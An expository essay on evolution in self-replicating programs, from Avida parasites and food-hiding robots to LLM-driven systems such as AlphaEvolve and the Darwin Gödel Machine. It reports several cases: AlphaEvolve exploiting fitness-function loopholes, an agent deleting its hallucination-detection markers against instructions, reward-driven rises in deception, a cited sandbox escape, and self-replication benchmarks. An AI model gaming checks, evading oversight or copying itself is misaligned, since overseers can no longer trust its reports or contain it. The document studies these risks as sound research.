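Some programs can do damage before anyone puts them to use. The program that deleted the answer files destroyed real data while its researchers were still testing it. In a 1997 class competition at the University of Texas at Austin, students wrote programs to play five-in-a-row tic-tac-toe on an unlimited board. One entry was a neural network that had evolved to begin with a move very far away. Its opponents' programs tried to enlarge their record of the board to include the distant square, ran out of memory and crashed, which counted as a loss. Little was at stake, but the crashes happened during the contest, so checking the finished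 design would have come too late to prevent them. The organisers would have had to limit how far away a player could move, or how much memory a single move could make an opponent use.

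## Parasites, deception and cooperation among replicators

A variant's success often depends on which other variants are present. The tic-tac-toe network's distant opening move, for example, would probably have gained nothing against programs that stored only the occupied squares. When a variant's fitness changes with how common it is, biologists call the selection frequency-dependent.

Suppose programs meet in random pairs. Some carry their own copying routine. Others, called cheats, leave it out to save space and use their partner's. The table shows how many copies a program leaves after each kind of meeting.

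| | Partner has the routine | Partner is a cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Program with the routine | 3 | 2 |
| Cheat | 4 | 1 |

A rare cheat nearly always meets a program with the routine, so it leaves four copies while most programs leave three, and cheats spread. When cheats make up a share x of the population, they leave 4 − 3x copies on average, and programs with the routine leave 3 − x. The two are equal when x is one half. Above that share, cheats meet each other too often and decline. The population settles at half cheats, and the average program leaves 2.5 copies instead of the 3 it would leave if there were no cheats.

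The result depends heavily on how many copies two cheats leave when they meet. If each left 2.5 copies instead of 1, a cheat would leave more copies than a program with the routine, whichever partner it met. Cheats would then take over completely, although each program would leave fewer copies than before cheats appeared. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Some arguments about AI rely on the claim that selfish replication reliably produces cheating, parasitism and deception. The two versions of the table give a reason to doubt that it does so reliably, since the same temptation to cheat leads to a stalemate in one and a takeover in the other. Experiments can show which outcome occurs when the payoffs come from running programs.

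### Hosts that escaped into harder tasks

Avida's programs can't normally use each other's code, so *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) added parasites. A host earned the resources it needed to reproduce by performing any of Avida's nine logic functions, and hard functions earned no more than easy ones. A parasite could infect a host only if both performed at least one of the same functions. The parasite then used 80% of the host's processor time to copy itself.

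The researchers ran 50 populations with parasites and 50 without. EQU, the hardest function, evolved in 17 of the populations with parasites and in none of the others. Lenski and colleagues had evolved EQU without parasites by giving larger rewards for harder functions, so parasites partly substituted for those graded rewards.

All the hosts and parasites began with NOT, one of the two easiest functions. A host that switched to another function escaped the existing parasites, but as its descendants became common, so did parasites that could perform the new function. The parasites also kept their old functions, often performing four or five while most hosts performed only one. Hosts didn't alternate indefinitely between two easy functions because returning to an old one gave little protection. The functions that few parasites performed were usually harder.

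Zaman and colleagues tested this explanation by changing the parasites' evolution.

| Treatment | Complexity of the hosts' functions |
|---|---|
| Parasites evolve in response to hosts | Highest |
| Mix of parasites frozen at its halfway state | Lower, but above hosts without parasites |
| Parasites replayed from an earlier run, so they change but don't respond | Lower, but above hosts without parasites |
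| One resistant host and one infective parasite kept at each step | No different from hosts without parasites |

The last treatment removed the variety of parasites that had made old functions useless. Hosts that coevolved with parasites also became better at switching functions. Single mutations that replaced one function with another were more than ten times as common in these hosts as in hosts that evolved alone.

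The researchers supplied the parasites and chose the 80%, so this experiment can't show that replication leads to parasitism. It does show that parasites need not ruin the population they feed on. In 12 of the 50 runs, the parasites died out.

A simpler model gives more mixed results. In *How Turing parasites expand the computational landscape of digital life* (Seoane and Solé, 2019), hosts earn rewards by predicting a string of bits, and parasites earn a share of those rewards by predicting the hosts. Hosts often became more complex despite a penalty for complexity, but some ecosystems collapsed. Hosts could also escape parasites by making some guesses at random, which made them harder to predict but worse at their own task. This helped only against parasites of moderate strength, because weak ones died out anyway and strong ones survived even on completely unpredictable hosts.

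### Robots that hid the food

In *The evolution of information suppression in communicating robots with conflicting interests*, Mitri, Floreano and Keller (2009) simulated robots searching for food in a square arena three metres across. Food and poison both gave off red light, and a robot could tell them apart only at very close range. It gained a point for each time step near the food and lost one for each time step near the poison. Each robot could also emit blue light, which the others could see.

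The population had 100 groups of ten robots. After each generation, the software took the best-scoring 20%, mutated and recombined their genomes, and shuffled the offspring into new groups, so group members were no more closely related than robots picked at random. Only eight robots could feed at once, so a robot at the food risked being crowded out by others. The researchers repeated the experiment 20 times, for 500 generations each.

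At first the robots emitted blue light at random. As they got better at finding food and staying near it, more of them gathered around it, and their light made the food easier for others to find. Robots evolved to move towards blue light, so emitting it near food became a disadvantage. The light gave the most information about where the food was in generation 16. Over the next 30 generations, robots emitted less light, especially near the food, and much of that information disappeared.

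The light still carried some information. In the last ten generations, 61.5% of robots never emitted light near the food, but 11.2% emitted it there more than half the time. Mitri and colleagues attribute this to feedback. As the light became less informative, robots responded to it less, so a robot that lit up near food lost less by doing so. Selection against lighting up near food therefore weakened before it had eliminated the behavior. The evidence for this link is modest, since the correlation between the robots' response and the strength of selection averaged only 0.13 and was significant in 11 of the 20 repetitions.

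National Geographic's *Robots evolve to deceive one another* calls the result deception, a word that usually implies an intention to make someone believe something false. These robots had a small network connecting 11 inputs directly to three outputs, and nothing in the experiment required them to represent what another robot believed.

Biologists and philosophers also use a broader idea, functional deception, which requires no intention. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, cite fireflies and butterflies that have evolved to mislead predators or prey. Krstić favours a definition under which a state is deceptive if its function is to mislead and it does mislead, even if the deceiver sends no signal. A trait's function here is roughly the effect that led selection to favour it.

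On that definition, the Avida programs that stopped copying during Ofria's test are a clear case of deception, because stopping was favoured for making fast copiers pass as slow ones. The robots are a less clear case. Selection favoured darkness near the food because it kept rivals away, but a rival that sees no light has lost information without necessarily being misled. The remaining light still gave some information about where the food was. "Information suppression", the phrase in the paper's title, describes the robots' behaviour more accurately than "deception".

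### When selection favours helping

The robots that hid food were competing with strangers. Selection can favour costly help if it goes to programs that are likely to carry the same helping variant. *Hamilton's rule*, from the biologist W. D. Hamilton's work of 1964, says that helping spreads when

rb > c

Here c is the fitness the helper loses, b is the fitness the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness. Suppose a share p of the population are helpers, and a program's partner is its exact copy with probability r and otherwise a random member of the population. A helper loses c and receives help with probability r + (1 − r)p. A program that doesn't help loses no fitness and receives help with probability (1 − r)p. The helper's net advantage is therefore rb − c for any p.

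Relatedness in Hamilton's rule is a statistical measure of similarity, so individuals can be related in this sense without belonging to the same family. *The inclusive fitness controversy* notes that the most general form of the rule applies to all natural selection, so how much it explains is open to debate.

Waibel, Floreano and Keller (2011), in *A Quantitative Test of Hamilton's Rule for the Evolution of Altruism*, tested the rule on simulated robots that pushed food items to a white wall. A robot could keep the reward for an item or give it up so that the other seven robots in its group shared a reward of a different size. The researchers changed the two rewards to set the ratio of c (what the robot gave up) to b (what the others gained), and set relatedness by filling groups with different mixtures of clones. For example, seven clones and one unrelated robot gave an average relatedness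 of 0.75.

They tested five levels of relatedness (r) with five cost-to-benefit ratios (c/b), and ran 20 populations for each of the 25 combinations. Each population had 200 groups of eight robots and evolved for 500 generations. Robots started out sharing about half their food. Sharing rose to a high level whenever r was greater than c/b and fell to a low level whenever r was smaller. When the two were equal, average sharing stayed near one half, but populations differed widely, as expected from genetic drift.

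In every population, the software copied robots in proportion to the rewards they received, with no bonus for generosity. The researchers could get almost no sharing or a great deal of it by changing only which robots were grouped together.

The experiment was a favourable test in one respect, because the value of sharing an item didn't depend on how many other robots shared, which ruled out frequency dependence of the kind in the first table. It was demanding in other respects, since simple versions of the theory assume that mutations have small effects, but over 40% of the mutations that Waibel and colleagues tested changed a robot's foraging performance by more than a quarter. The rule still predicted when sharing would evolve.

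Relatedness doesn't guarantee cooperation when cooperation is hard to evolve. In *To Cooperate or Not to Cooperate*, simulated robots could hunt "hares" alone or "stags" together. Even when every robot hunted with its own clone, populations that began by hunting hares evolved the cooperative strategy in only 4 of 30 runs.

### One budget for computing, stealing and copying

In both robot experiments, outside software did the copying, so a robot never had to save energy for reproduction. In *Tapes Together Strong*, Jha, Cicala and colleagues (2026) made self-replicators use one energy budget for everything, including copying themselves. The experiment started with 16,384 random 32-byte programs in Z80 machine code.

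1. Each program receives 24 units of energy, and the system joins it to a partner to make a shared 64-byte memory.
2. Both programs run. Every instruction costs one unit, and a program's chance of executing the next instruction equals its share of the pair's energy.
3. A program can copy itself only by writing over its partner's half of the memory.
4. The system splits the memory in two. Each half keeps its unspent energy, up to a maximum of 255 units.

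The language includes a STEAL instruction, which takes energy from the partner, gives the thief 80% of it and destroys the rest. Suppose copying takes 11 instructions, as in an efficient hand-written replicator, and a thief steals 10 units of energy per meeting. Each program's energy then changes as follows.

| | Partner doesn't steal | Partner steals |
|---|---|---|
| Program doesn't steal | +13 | +3 |
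| Program steals | +21 | +11 |

Stealing brings in more energy whatever the partner does, so this is another prisoner's dilemma. But when Jha and colleagues let populations evolve from random code, self-replicators appeared and stealing stayed rare, even though partners met at random and could not remember each other.

The table shows energy, but selection depends on the number of copies. A thief that steals with every write may exhaust the pair's energy before it finishes copying itself. If it steals δ units per write, each write uses 1 + 0.2δ units of the pair's energy. A pair with no saved energy has 48 units, so the thief cannot make 11 writes if δ exceeds about 16.8. Programs that don't steal can save energy from one round to the next, which lets them run faster than a partner with less energy. In one encounter that the researchers traced, such a program overwrote a thief before the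 thief had finished copying itself.

Constant mutation might have kept stealing rare by breaking the code for it. To rule this out, the researchers turned mutation off and seeded 1% of a random population with working replicators and 1% with the STEAL instruction. Thieves stayed below 20%, and stealing was much rarer when each theft took 32 units than when it took 16.

Starvation doesn't explain all the results. In another set of runs, the researchers varied the size of each theft and the fraction that the thief kept. Thieves averaged between 17% and 21% of the population at every efficiency from 25% to 95%, although inefficient theft should starve them sooner. They still made up 30% at the largest theft size, 64 units. Some thieves may have avoided starvation by not stealing at every write.

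Jha and colleagues think it also matters that programs can evolve how and when they copy themselves. They tested this in a simpler model with random pairing and no mutation, where two thieves lose energy when they meet and the richer program is more likely to copy itself over its partner. Thieves took over when copying depended on energy after the theft, but lost when it depended on energy before the theft, because the stolen energy came too late to help in that meeting. Thieves also lost when copying came before any stealing, because every interaction was then between two copies of the same program, which raised relatedness in Hamilton's rule to one.

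Stealing did spread widely in one version of the full system, where the richer program always ran first, each theft took 16 units, and programs above a certain energy level received no free energy. So a fairly small change to the rules can make stealing advantageous.

"Cooperation" also has a weak meaning in most of these experiments. Jha and colleagues call a program cooperative if it doesn't steal while copying itself, even though it still reproduces by erasing its partner's code. Most of these programs don't meet the stricter definition in *Evolution of Adaptive Behaviour in Robots by Means of Darwinian Selection*, which requires an act to raise the fitness of both parties.

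In a further experiment, paired programs could earn energy by adding a fixed number to their own input, which rewarded only themselves, or by adding the two partners' inputs together, which rewarded both. Each received 144 units if both chose the joint task and 120 if both worked alone. If only one did the joint task, it received 48 and its partner 168. The joint task nevertheless became the more common choice, and stealing rose briefly before falling again. But when programs had to evolve their own way of passing inputs to each other, joint solutions became much rarer.

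### Neighbours, repeated meetings and shared resources

Cheats do best among unrelated programs that have something to take. In the first part of *Evolutionary robotics simulations help explain why reciprocity is rare in nature*, robots paired with strangers evolved to help them less often than chance, while robots paired with their own clones evolved to help often. *Conflict of interest and signal interference* reports a similar pattern in evolving bacteria, whose chemical signalling partly broke down when researchers lowered their relatedness.

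Spatial structure can raise relatedness, because copies often stay near their parents. A review by Kay, Keller and Lehmann, described in *How does altruism evolve?* on the biology blog Why Evolution Is True, found that spatial structure favours altruism only when it creates enough relatedness to satisfy Hamilton's rule. Proximity alone does not protect programs from parasites, since Tierra's parasites depended on nearby hosts.

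In the energy experiments, space mattered most when some places supplied more energy than others. Populations that mixed freely got stuck with simple copiers that had little energy. When programs met only their four neighbours, efficient copiers evolved in the rich areas and later spread to the poor ones.

Repeated contact can favour cooperation between unrelated programs if they can remember how a partner behaved. Suppose each program helps until its partner fails to, and the two meet again with probability w after each round. Two such programs gain b − c per round for an average of 1/(1 − w) rounds. A cheat gains b once and then nothing. Helping is the better strategy when

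wb > c

When programs meet repeatedly, the chance of another meeting, w, plays the same part as relatedness does in Hamilton's rule. But this kind of cooperation requires a program to recognise its partner, remember their last meeting and act on it, while a program that always helps its own clones needs none of these abilities. If programs can easily change partners or identities, w is close to zero and cheats do well.

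The effect of a shared resource depends on whether cheats damage what they need to copy themselves. In the energy experiments, two thieves could leave each other too little energy to copy themselves. When Jha and colleagues changed their simpler model so that two thieves still gained energy, cooperators kept a substantial share of the population but no longer took over. In the robot arena, the robots competed for space around the food, which never ran out. If all ten robots had had room to feed undisturbed, a robot would have lost little by revealing the food, and there would have been little selection for hiding it.

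These experiments support the claim that selection for copying favours exploitation when a variant can take something from unrelated programs and still reproduce well afterwards, but not the broader claim that it reliably produces cheating. The researchers largely set these conditions in advance by choosing whether programs could steal, share or emit light, so we can't infer from their results how often parasites would arise in systems not designed to study them.

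## Evolving agents built on language models

In the experiments described so far, variation came from random copying errors and recombination. A language model can supply it instead. This is a neural network, trained on huge amounts of text including program code, that writes new text in response to a prompt. If the prompt contains a program and its score, the model can write a changed version that usually still runs. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Joel Lehman, who led the collection of evolved surprises, and his colleagues used models trained on code this way in 2023.

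### How AlphaEvolve works

*AlphaEvolve* (Novikov, Vũ and colleagues, 2025) describes a genetic algorithm of this kind from Google DeepMind. The user supplies a starting program, marks the blocks of code that may change, and writes a fitness function. The system then repeats these steps.

1. The controlling software draws a parent program from a database, along with several other programs found earlier.
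2. It puts them into a prompt with their scores, some instructions and any advice from the user.
3. A language model replies with edits, each giving a passage to find in the parent and a passage to put in its place.
4. The software applies the edits and runs the fitness function on the result. The user can arrange the tests from easy to hard, so that weak programs drop out early.
5. The software adds the new program and its score to the database, which aims to keep a variety of good programs as well as the very best.

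The marked blocks of code evolve, and the instructions in the prompt can too. The fitness function, the rest of the code, the rules for choosing parents and the language models stay fixed. In 2025 the models were Gemini 2.0 Flash, which made many quick proposals, and Gemini 2.0 Pro, which made fewer, better ones. *New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* (2026) contrasts the use of fixed models with methods that retrain a model on the problem it has to solve.

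For many mathematical problems, the evolving program is a search routine rather than an answer. It gets a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far, and is scored on the quality of what it finds. One slow, computationally intensive call to a language model can therefore lead to millions of trials that each take little computation.

AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method that uses complex numbers to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices with 48 multiplications of single numbers. The schoolbook method takes 64, and a method that Volker Strassen published in 1969 takes 49. For 56 years, nobody found a method for ordinary numbers that took fewer than 49 and also worked block by block on larger matrices. AlphaEvolve began with a standard search routine and, over 15 mutations, changed how the routine took steps, measured its errors and added random noise.

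On a set of more than 50 mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and beat it in about 20%. At Google, it evolved a rule for assigning jobs to machines that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing capacity. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, and it also sped up a piece of code used to train them by 23%, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Human engineers decided to install the change.

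Novikov and colleagues also tested whether evolution contributed anything beyond the language model. They gave the model the same starting program every time, so no improvement could pass from one proposal to the next. Without evolution, the system did clearly worse on both problems they tried, which were matrix multiplication and packing spheres around a central sphere.

### Designed changes and blind ones

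The changes a language model makes to a program depend on the parent's code, the earlier scores and whatever else is in the prompt, whereas a random mutation is no more likely to occur when it would help. Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025), in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, applied AlphaEvolve to 67 problems. One was to find a set of points in a finite grid that had a certain geometric property and left out as many points as possible. At first the system's sets left out relatively few. After the researchers told it that a set could leave out many more, and gave the number, it immediately found much better sets and eventually reached that number. Random mutation could not have used this hint. Such sets were already known to mathematicians, though, so the hint may have helped the model to reproduce something in its training data.

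A language model can also make several changes at once that work only in combination. In Avida, no population evolved the logic function EQU when only EQU was rewarded. A language model trained on logic textbooks could probably write EQU as five NAND steps in a single attempt. Being able to combine changes in this way lets a system reach complex results in far fewer trials. AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands of proposals from its models, while its predecessor FunSearch, which used smaller models, needed millions.

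The disadvantage is that a model's proposals may be too similar. Georgiev and colleagues found that a more capable model usually made better suggestions, but runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally also used cheap ones. They think the weaker model helped by adding variety.

Designed variation also changes how long a built-in instruction lasts. The earlier estimates for the loss of a restraint assumed that errors hit every instruction equally often, which may not hold when a language model makes the edits. The model might copy the restraint faithfully for thousands of generations, especially if a comment in the code explains its purpose, or it might delete the whole restraint in one edit because it prevents a higher score.

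Even with a better source of variation, evolving programs can exploit a flawed fitness function. Georgiev and colleagues report a "cheating phenomenon" in which AlphaEvolve exploited loopholes in the set-up instead of solving the problem. In some problems, for example, a function had to be positive everywhere, but the fitness function checked it only at separate points, so a program could score well with a function that dipped below zero between them. In other cases, AlphaEvolve exploited unreliable answers from a cheap language model. The researchers don't report how often this happened.

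Google's engineers ran other checks on the results they put to use. They tested the job-assignment rule on recent workloads that had not been used to evolve it, then measured its effect in the data centres. They evolved the training code on half of the collected examples and tested it on the other half.

### An agent that edits its own code

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, built a system whose programs write their own successors, unlike AlphaEvolve's. The name refers to Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice for most changes, so Zhang and colleagues used tests instead.

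The evolving program is a coding agent, which consists of a language model and the software that gives it tools and organises its work. The first agent had two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. An agent's chance of being picked rises with its score and falls with the number of working children it has. The language model examines the parent's test results and proposes a new feature, and the parent adds the feature to its own code. The system tests the resulting agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code.

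| | AlphaEvolve | Darwin Gödel Machine |
|---|---|---|
| What evolves | Marked blocks of a program, and optionally the prompt | The agent's tools, prompts and way of working |
| What writes the changes | Language models outside the evolving program | The parent agent |
| Language model | Fixed | Fixed |
| What sets the score | The user's fitness function | A coding benchmark |
| What chooses parents and stores offspring | Fixed outside software | Fixed outside software |

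The Darwin Gödel Machine is partly a self-replicator. A bad edit can leave an agent unable to write descendants, just as a mutation can leave a program in Tierra unable to copy itself. But no agent can start a new round, choose itself as a parent or enter itself in the archive. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry regards the system as breeding because humans chose the benchmarks.

The first agent solved 20% of a sample of tasks from SWE-bench, a benchmark of faults in real software projects. After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50%. In a test of 200 tasks, chance typically moves a score of 50% by about 3.5 percentage points, so chance can't plausibly explain a 30-point gain. The agents acquired more precise editing tools, and some made several attempts at a task and used a language model to pick the best.

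A second run used Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. The score rose from 14% to 38% on the 50 exercises that guided selection, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set. The first agent scored almost the same on both, so the 50 exercises were not unusually easy. About a third of the apparent gain came from luck or from features that suited those particular exercises, and the rest was real improvement.

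Two comparisons show that the improvement depended on letting agents use their better editing skills to make later agents, and on keeping an archive. Progress soon levelled off when the first agent wrote all the changes. When the system kept no archive and always modified the latest working version, one bad change made later progress harder. The line leading to the best SWE-bench agent contained two drops in score, similar to the harmful mutations on the way to EQU.

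The gains also carried over to another benchmark and to a newer language model. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the first agent's score. The agent evolved on Polyglot gained much less on SWE-bench, scoring 24.5% compared with the first agent's 20%. With the newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the first agent solved 19% of SWE-bench tasks and the evolved one solved 59.5%. Tricks specific to one benchmark probably couldn't have produced all of these gains.

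The same paper does contain a case of score gaming. Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents that hallucinate less, where hallucinating means writing out a fake result, such as a passed test, without running the tool. The scoring function detected hallucinations using markers that the software placed in the records of genuine tool use. One agent raised its score by removing the markers, which disabled the detection, even though the language model's prompt included an instruction to leave them alone. The program that deleted its answer files had succeeded in much the same way, by breaking the test, but it was produced by random mutation, which had no access to any instruction.

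The researchers report no harmful or malicious behaviour among the agents, which ran in isolated environments with time limits. They suggest that future systems include a component that the agents can't modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest. For the hallucination score, this would mean keeping the markers as well as the scoring function out of the agents' reach.

### Successors in 2026

Later systems change parts that the Darwin Gödel Machine left fixed. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the Huxley-Gödel Machine guides its search by estimating how productive an agent's whole line of descendants will be. An agent with a mediocre score can become a parent if its descendants tend to do well. In *Group-Evolving Agents* (2026), agents share experience, so a useful discovery can spread to other lineages.

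According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Hyperagents also makes the procedure for modifying agents editable. Evolution can then change more of the process that produces variation, so control depends more on the parts that remain fixed, above all the score.

*New Bounds for Zarankiewicz Numbers via Reinforced LLM Evolutionary Search* used OpenEvolve, an open-source imitation of AlphaEvolve, and Google Cloud's *Overview of AlphaEvolve* describes a version for customers, who supply their own code and measures of success. Many more people are therefore writing fitness functions, and not all of them will check for loopholes as carefully as the mathematicians did.

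### Drift when success is the reward

Coding benchmarks are poor measures of honesty and safety. Three studies from 2025 tested whether these qualities decline when a language model adapts to some other reward. All three found behavioural drift, but none bred a population of agents as the Darwin Gödel Machine does.

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, had language models write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for simulated audiences. They then trained the models on the audiences' responses, for instance by having a model imitate the messages the audiences preferred. The main results below are changes relative to the models before this training.

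| Reward | Improvement in the reward | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Sales | 6.3% | 14.0% more deceptive marketing |
| Votes | 4.9% | 22.3% more disinformation, 12.5% more populist rhetoric |
| Engagement | 7.5% | 188.6% more disinformation, 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour |

This happened even though the instructions told the models to stay truthful. The 188.6% increase means that disinformation nearly tripled, but it could still be rare if it started at a low rate. The audiences were language models simulating people, so the size of the effect on real customers or voters could be quite different.

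Selection in this experiment acts on messages. Training on the winning messages changes one model, but no model reproduces. The logic of the Price equation still applies to the messages. If false claims tend to win more engagement, a model that learns from the winners will make more false claims, whether or not anyone intended it.

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied agents that change their own memory, tools, workflow or underlying model. In one test, a coding agent refused 99.4% of harmful requests before it began using a memory of its past work, and 54.4% afterwards. The share it carried out successfully rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. This large change came from one agent accumulating experience, not from selection among agents.

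*Alignment Tipping Process*, by Han, Liu and colleagues (2025), comes closest to heredity. In one part, single agents learned from repeated experience that breaking a rule benefited them, and they increasingly broke it. In another, agents could see what had worked for others, and successful violations spread through the group by imitation. Imitation copies a strategy in a sense, and the strategy can spread faster than a gene because it doesn't have to wait for offspring. However, the agents themselves did not reproduce, and the experiments used two small models with about eight billion parameters each.

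These studies are stronger evidence about rewards than about evolution. Even a single agent can become less truthful or less cautious when it is rewarded for success but not for honesty. A population with heredity could preserve and multiply such a change, but it isn't needed to produce one.

### Harris's theory of self-designing AI

Nobody has yet run such agents for thousands of generations. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) works out what could happen if AI systems designed their own successors indefinitely. In his model, each program is a point on an infinite branching tree, and its possible successors are the next points along the branches. The process never returns to an earlier point, whereas standard models of genetic mutation usually allow a change to reverse.

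Fitness in this theory is the amount of computing resources that humans allocate to a program's descendants. Humans control it, but they don't control which successors a program designs. Let f<sub>m</sub> be the fitness of program m and Q<sub>nm</sub> the probability that m designs n. The amount of program n in the next generation is then

y<sub>n</sub>(t + 1) = Σ<sub>m</sub> Q<sub>nm</sub> f<sub>m</sub> y<sub>m</sub>(t)

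Mean fitness can fall indefinitely when programs design their own successors, whereas selection without mutation can't lower it. This happens, for example, if every program designs exactly one successor that is always slightly worse than its parent, because there is then no better alternative for selection to favour.

A program's long-run success depends on what Harris calls its lineage exponent, the average factor by which its line of descent grows per generation over a very long time. Suppose program A has a fitness of 4 but all its descendants have a fitness of 1, while program B and all its descendants have a fitness of 2. A's line is twice the size of B's after one generation, and the two are equal after two. After ten, the size of A's line is still 4, while B's is 1,024, or 99.6% of the total. The lineage exponents are 1 for A and 2 for B. The Huxley-Gödel Machine's method of choosing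 parents is similar in that it also uses more than an agent's own score.

Harris proves that mean fitness rises to the highest reachable value under two conditions. Fitness must have an upper limit, and every program must have at least a fixed probability η of designing a locked copy of itself. A locked copy has the same fitness as the original and produces only further locked copies. Designing bad successors therefore can't make good programs vanish. Their locked copies keep multiplying at a steady rate, and the copies with the highest fitness eventually outnumber everything else.

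A weaker condition requires only that each program has a probability of at least η of designing a successor at least as fit as itself. Mean fitness may then oscillate forever, but its long-run geometric average cannot fall below η times the highest reachable fitness. If η is 0.1 and the highest fitness is 10, the average is only guaranteed to be at least 1, which is just enough to keep the population from shrinking. If fitness has no upper limit, even locking does not prevent very unfit programs from repeatedly making up a large share of the population.

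High fitness benefits people only if fitter programs are also more useful. Harris shows that if the average usefulness of programs varies smoothly with their fitness and stays within limits, it settles at its value at maximum fitness. That value may be low. And if a single bad program could cause a catastrophe, having nearly all the others close to maximum fitness doesn't ensure safety.

Harris's main result for alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, is that a population of programs can evolve toward maximum deception even when deception adds little to fitness. Suppose human evaluators allocate resources, and a program's fitness is the sum of its real capability and its skill at deceiving them. Suppose also that programs inherit the two independently. If capability can add at most 10 and deception at most 1, only a program with the maximum of both can reach the highest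 total, 11. Under the locking conditions, the population approaches this maximum, and any positive contribution from deception is enough for this to happen in the long run.

The result depends on the two contributions being added together and varying independently. If a program could deceive well only by giving up capability, no program could reach the total of 11, and the population would move towards whichever combination scored highest, which could be an honest one. The theorem also gives no timescale, and a small advantage for deception might take a very long time to have much effect.

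Harris suggests allocating resources by objective tests instead of human judgement, which would remove the reward for deceiving people. He accepts that programs could still game the tests. Ofria's filter was automatic, yet programs evolved that copied themselves slowly during its tests and quickly afterwards. So under objective tests, programs may evolve to game the tests instead of deceiving people directly, and people who rely on the results would still be misled.

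The theory also leaves out things that existing systems do. Harris's programs cannot communicate, combine parts of one another's code or adjust their designs to the rest of the population. AlphaEvolve puts several earlier programs into one prompt, so a new program can borrow from all of them. The Darwin Gödel Machine fits the tree better because each agent has one parent, but an agent's chance of being chosen as a parent again falls as it has more children. Its fitness therefore changes over time, whereas Harris's proofs require each program's fitness to be fixed.

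## Self-copying programs on real computers and networks

In AlphaEvolve and the Darwin Gödel Machine, outside software selects which programs reproduce, so switching off that software ends the evolution. Computer viruses and worms have spread across real networks for decades without such software, but they have hardly evolved. Tierra's programs evolved readily but never spread beyond the experiment. A program that could both spread and evolve on ordinary computers would be much harder to control than viruses, worms or Tierra's programs.

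### Code that means nothing to the host

Ray considered letting programs evolve in the machine code of a real computer but decided against it. His most urgent reason was that they might become viruses or worms whose changing genomes would make them hard to eradicate, so Tierra's programs run only on a simulated processor.

A real computer stores a Tierra program only as data, a row of numbers in memory. The simulator reads each number and carries out the instruction it stands for in Tierra's language. Run directly on a real processor, the same numbers would stand for different instructions or for none, and the program would almost certainly crash. It would also lack the "divide" instruction and the search for templates, which the simulator supplies.

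Tierra's language has no instruction for opening a file or using a network, and mutation can only turn one of its 32 instructions into another. To escape, a program would need a fault in the simulator that let it write outside its allotted memory, and what it wrote there would have to happen to work as code on the host. Evolved programs can exploit faults in simulators, as Sims's swimming creatures did, but those creatures gained speed from the fault immediately. A Tierra program would gain no extra copies from writing outside its memory if the host never ran what it wrote.

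Agents built on language models lack this protection. Those in the Darwin Gödel Machine write ordinary code and issue ordinary commands, which also work on other computers, so Zhang and colleagues had to confine them in a sandbox, an environment that restricts what a program can reach. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) cites an incident in which Anthropic's model Mythos escaped from a sandbox, although it did not copy itself.

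### Why viruses have hardly evolved

Ray wrote that viruses and worms can replicate but, fortunately, not evolve. LaBar and colleagues also mention computer viruses as a reason to doubt that everything able to copy itself can evolve.

Ray's explanation is that real machine code, like Core War's language, is brittle. Many processors use 32-bit instructions, which allows about 4.3 billion different instructions, and a random change to one will almost certainly break the program.

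Brittleness is probably only part of the explanation. Cicala and colleagues saw self-replicators arise and improve in machine code for the Z80, a real microprocessor. But their system kept mutating the programs, whereas ordinary computers copy files almost perfectly. Suppose a worm makes a million copies, one copy in 10,000 contains an error, and one error in 1,000 helps the worm spread. The worm has only about a one in ten chance of producing even one improved copy.

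People supply the useful variation instead, much as the players of Core War did. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues point out in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (2026) that a conventional worm carries a fixed set of attacks that its author chose. Once defenders have patched the flaws those attacks exploit, the worm has no other way in until someone writes a new version. Even so, the WannaCry worm did serious harm without evolving, encrypting data on hundreds of thousands of systems within days in 2017.

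### Tests of self-replication by AI systems

Language models can write working changes to code, so they could remove some of these obstacles. But they are much larger than a virus. A model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, can take up many gigabytes. To copy itself, an AI system has to get the weights and the software around them onto another machine and start them there.

RepliBench, which the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, tests parts of this process separately. Its tasks include buying computing power from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require. The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results for 11 of the benchmark's 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 had a success rate below 5%, and by summer 2025 two models had exceeded 60%.

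Models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at installing a copy and keeping access to the machine it ran on. A real attempt would need every stage to succeed, and with a 60% chance at each of four independent stages, the chance of completing all four is 13%. The tasks are also simpler than their real counterparts. According to the AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, even a perfect score would not show that a model could copy itself in the real world, or that it would try to without instructions.

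RepliBench also reports that Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks. A task counted as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten attempts, so a score above 50% doesn't mean the model usually succeeds. A model with a 6.7% chance of success per attempt would pass half the time.

In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested the whole self-copying process on a target the system could already access. A trial succeeded if a separate copy was running and responding at the end. Of 32 systems, 11 could do this. Success rose from one trial in ten for a model with 14 billion parameters (weights) to seven in ten for one with 123 billion, but each system had only ten trials.

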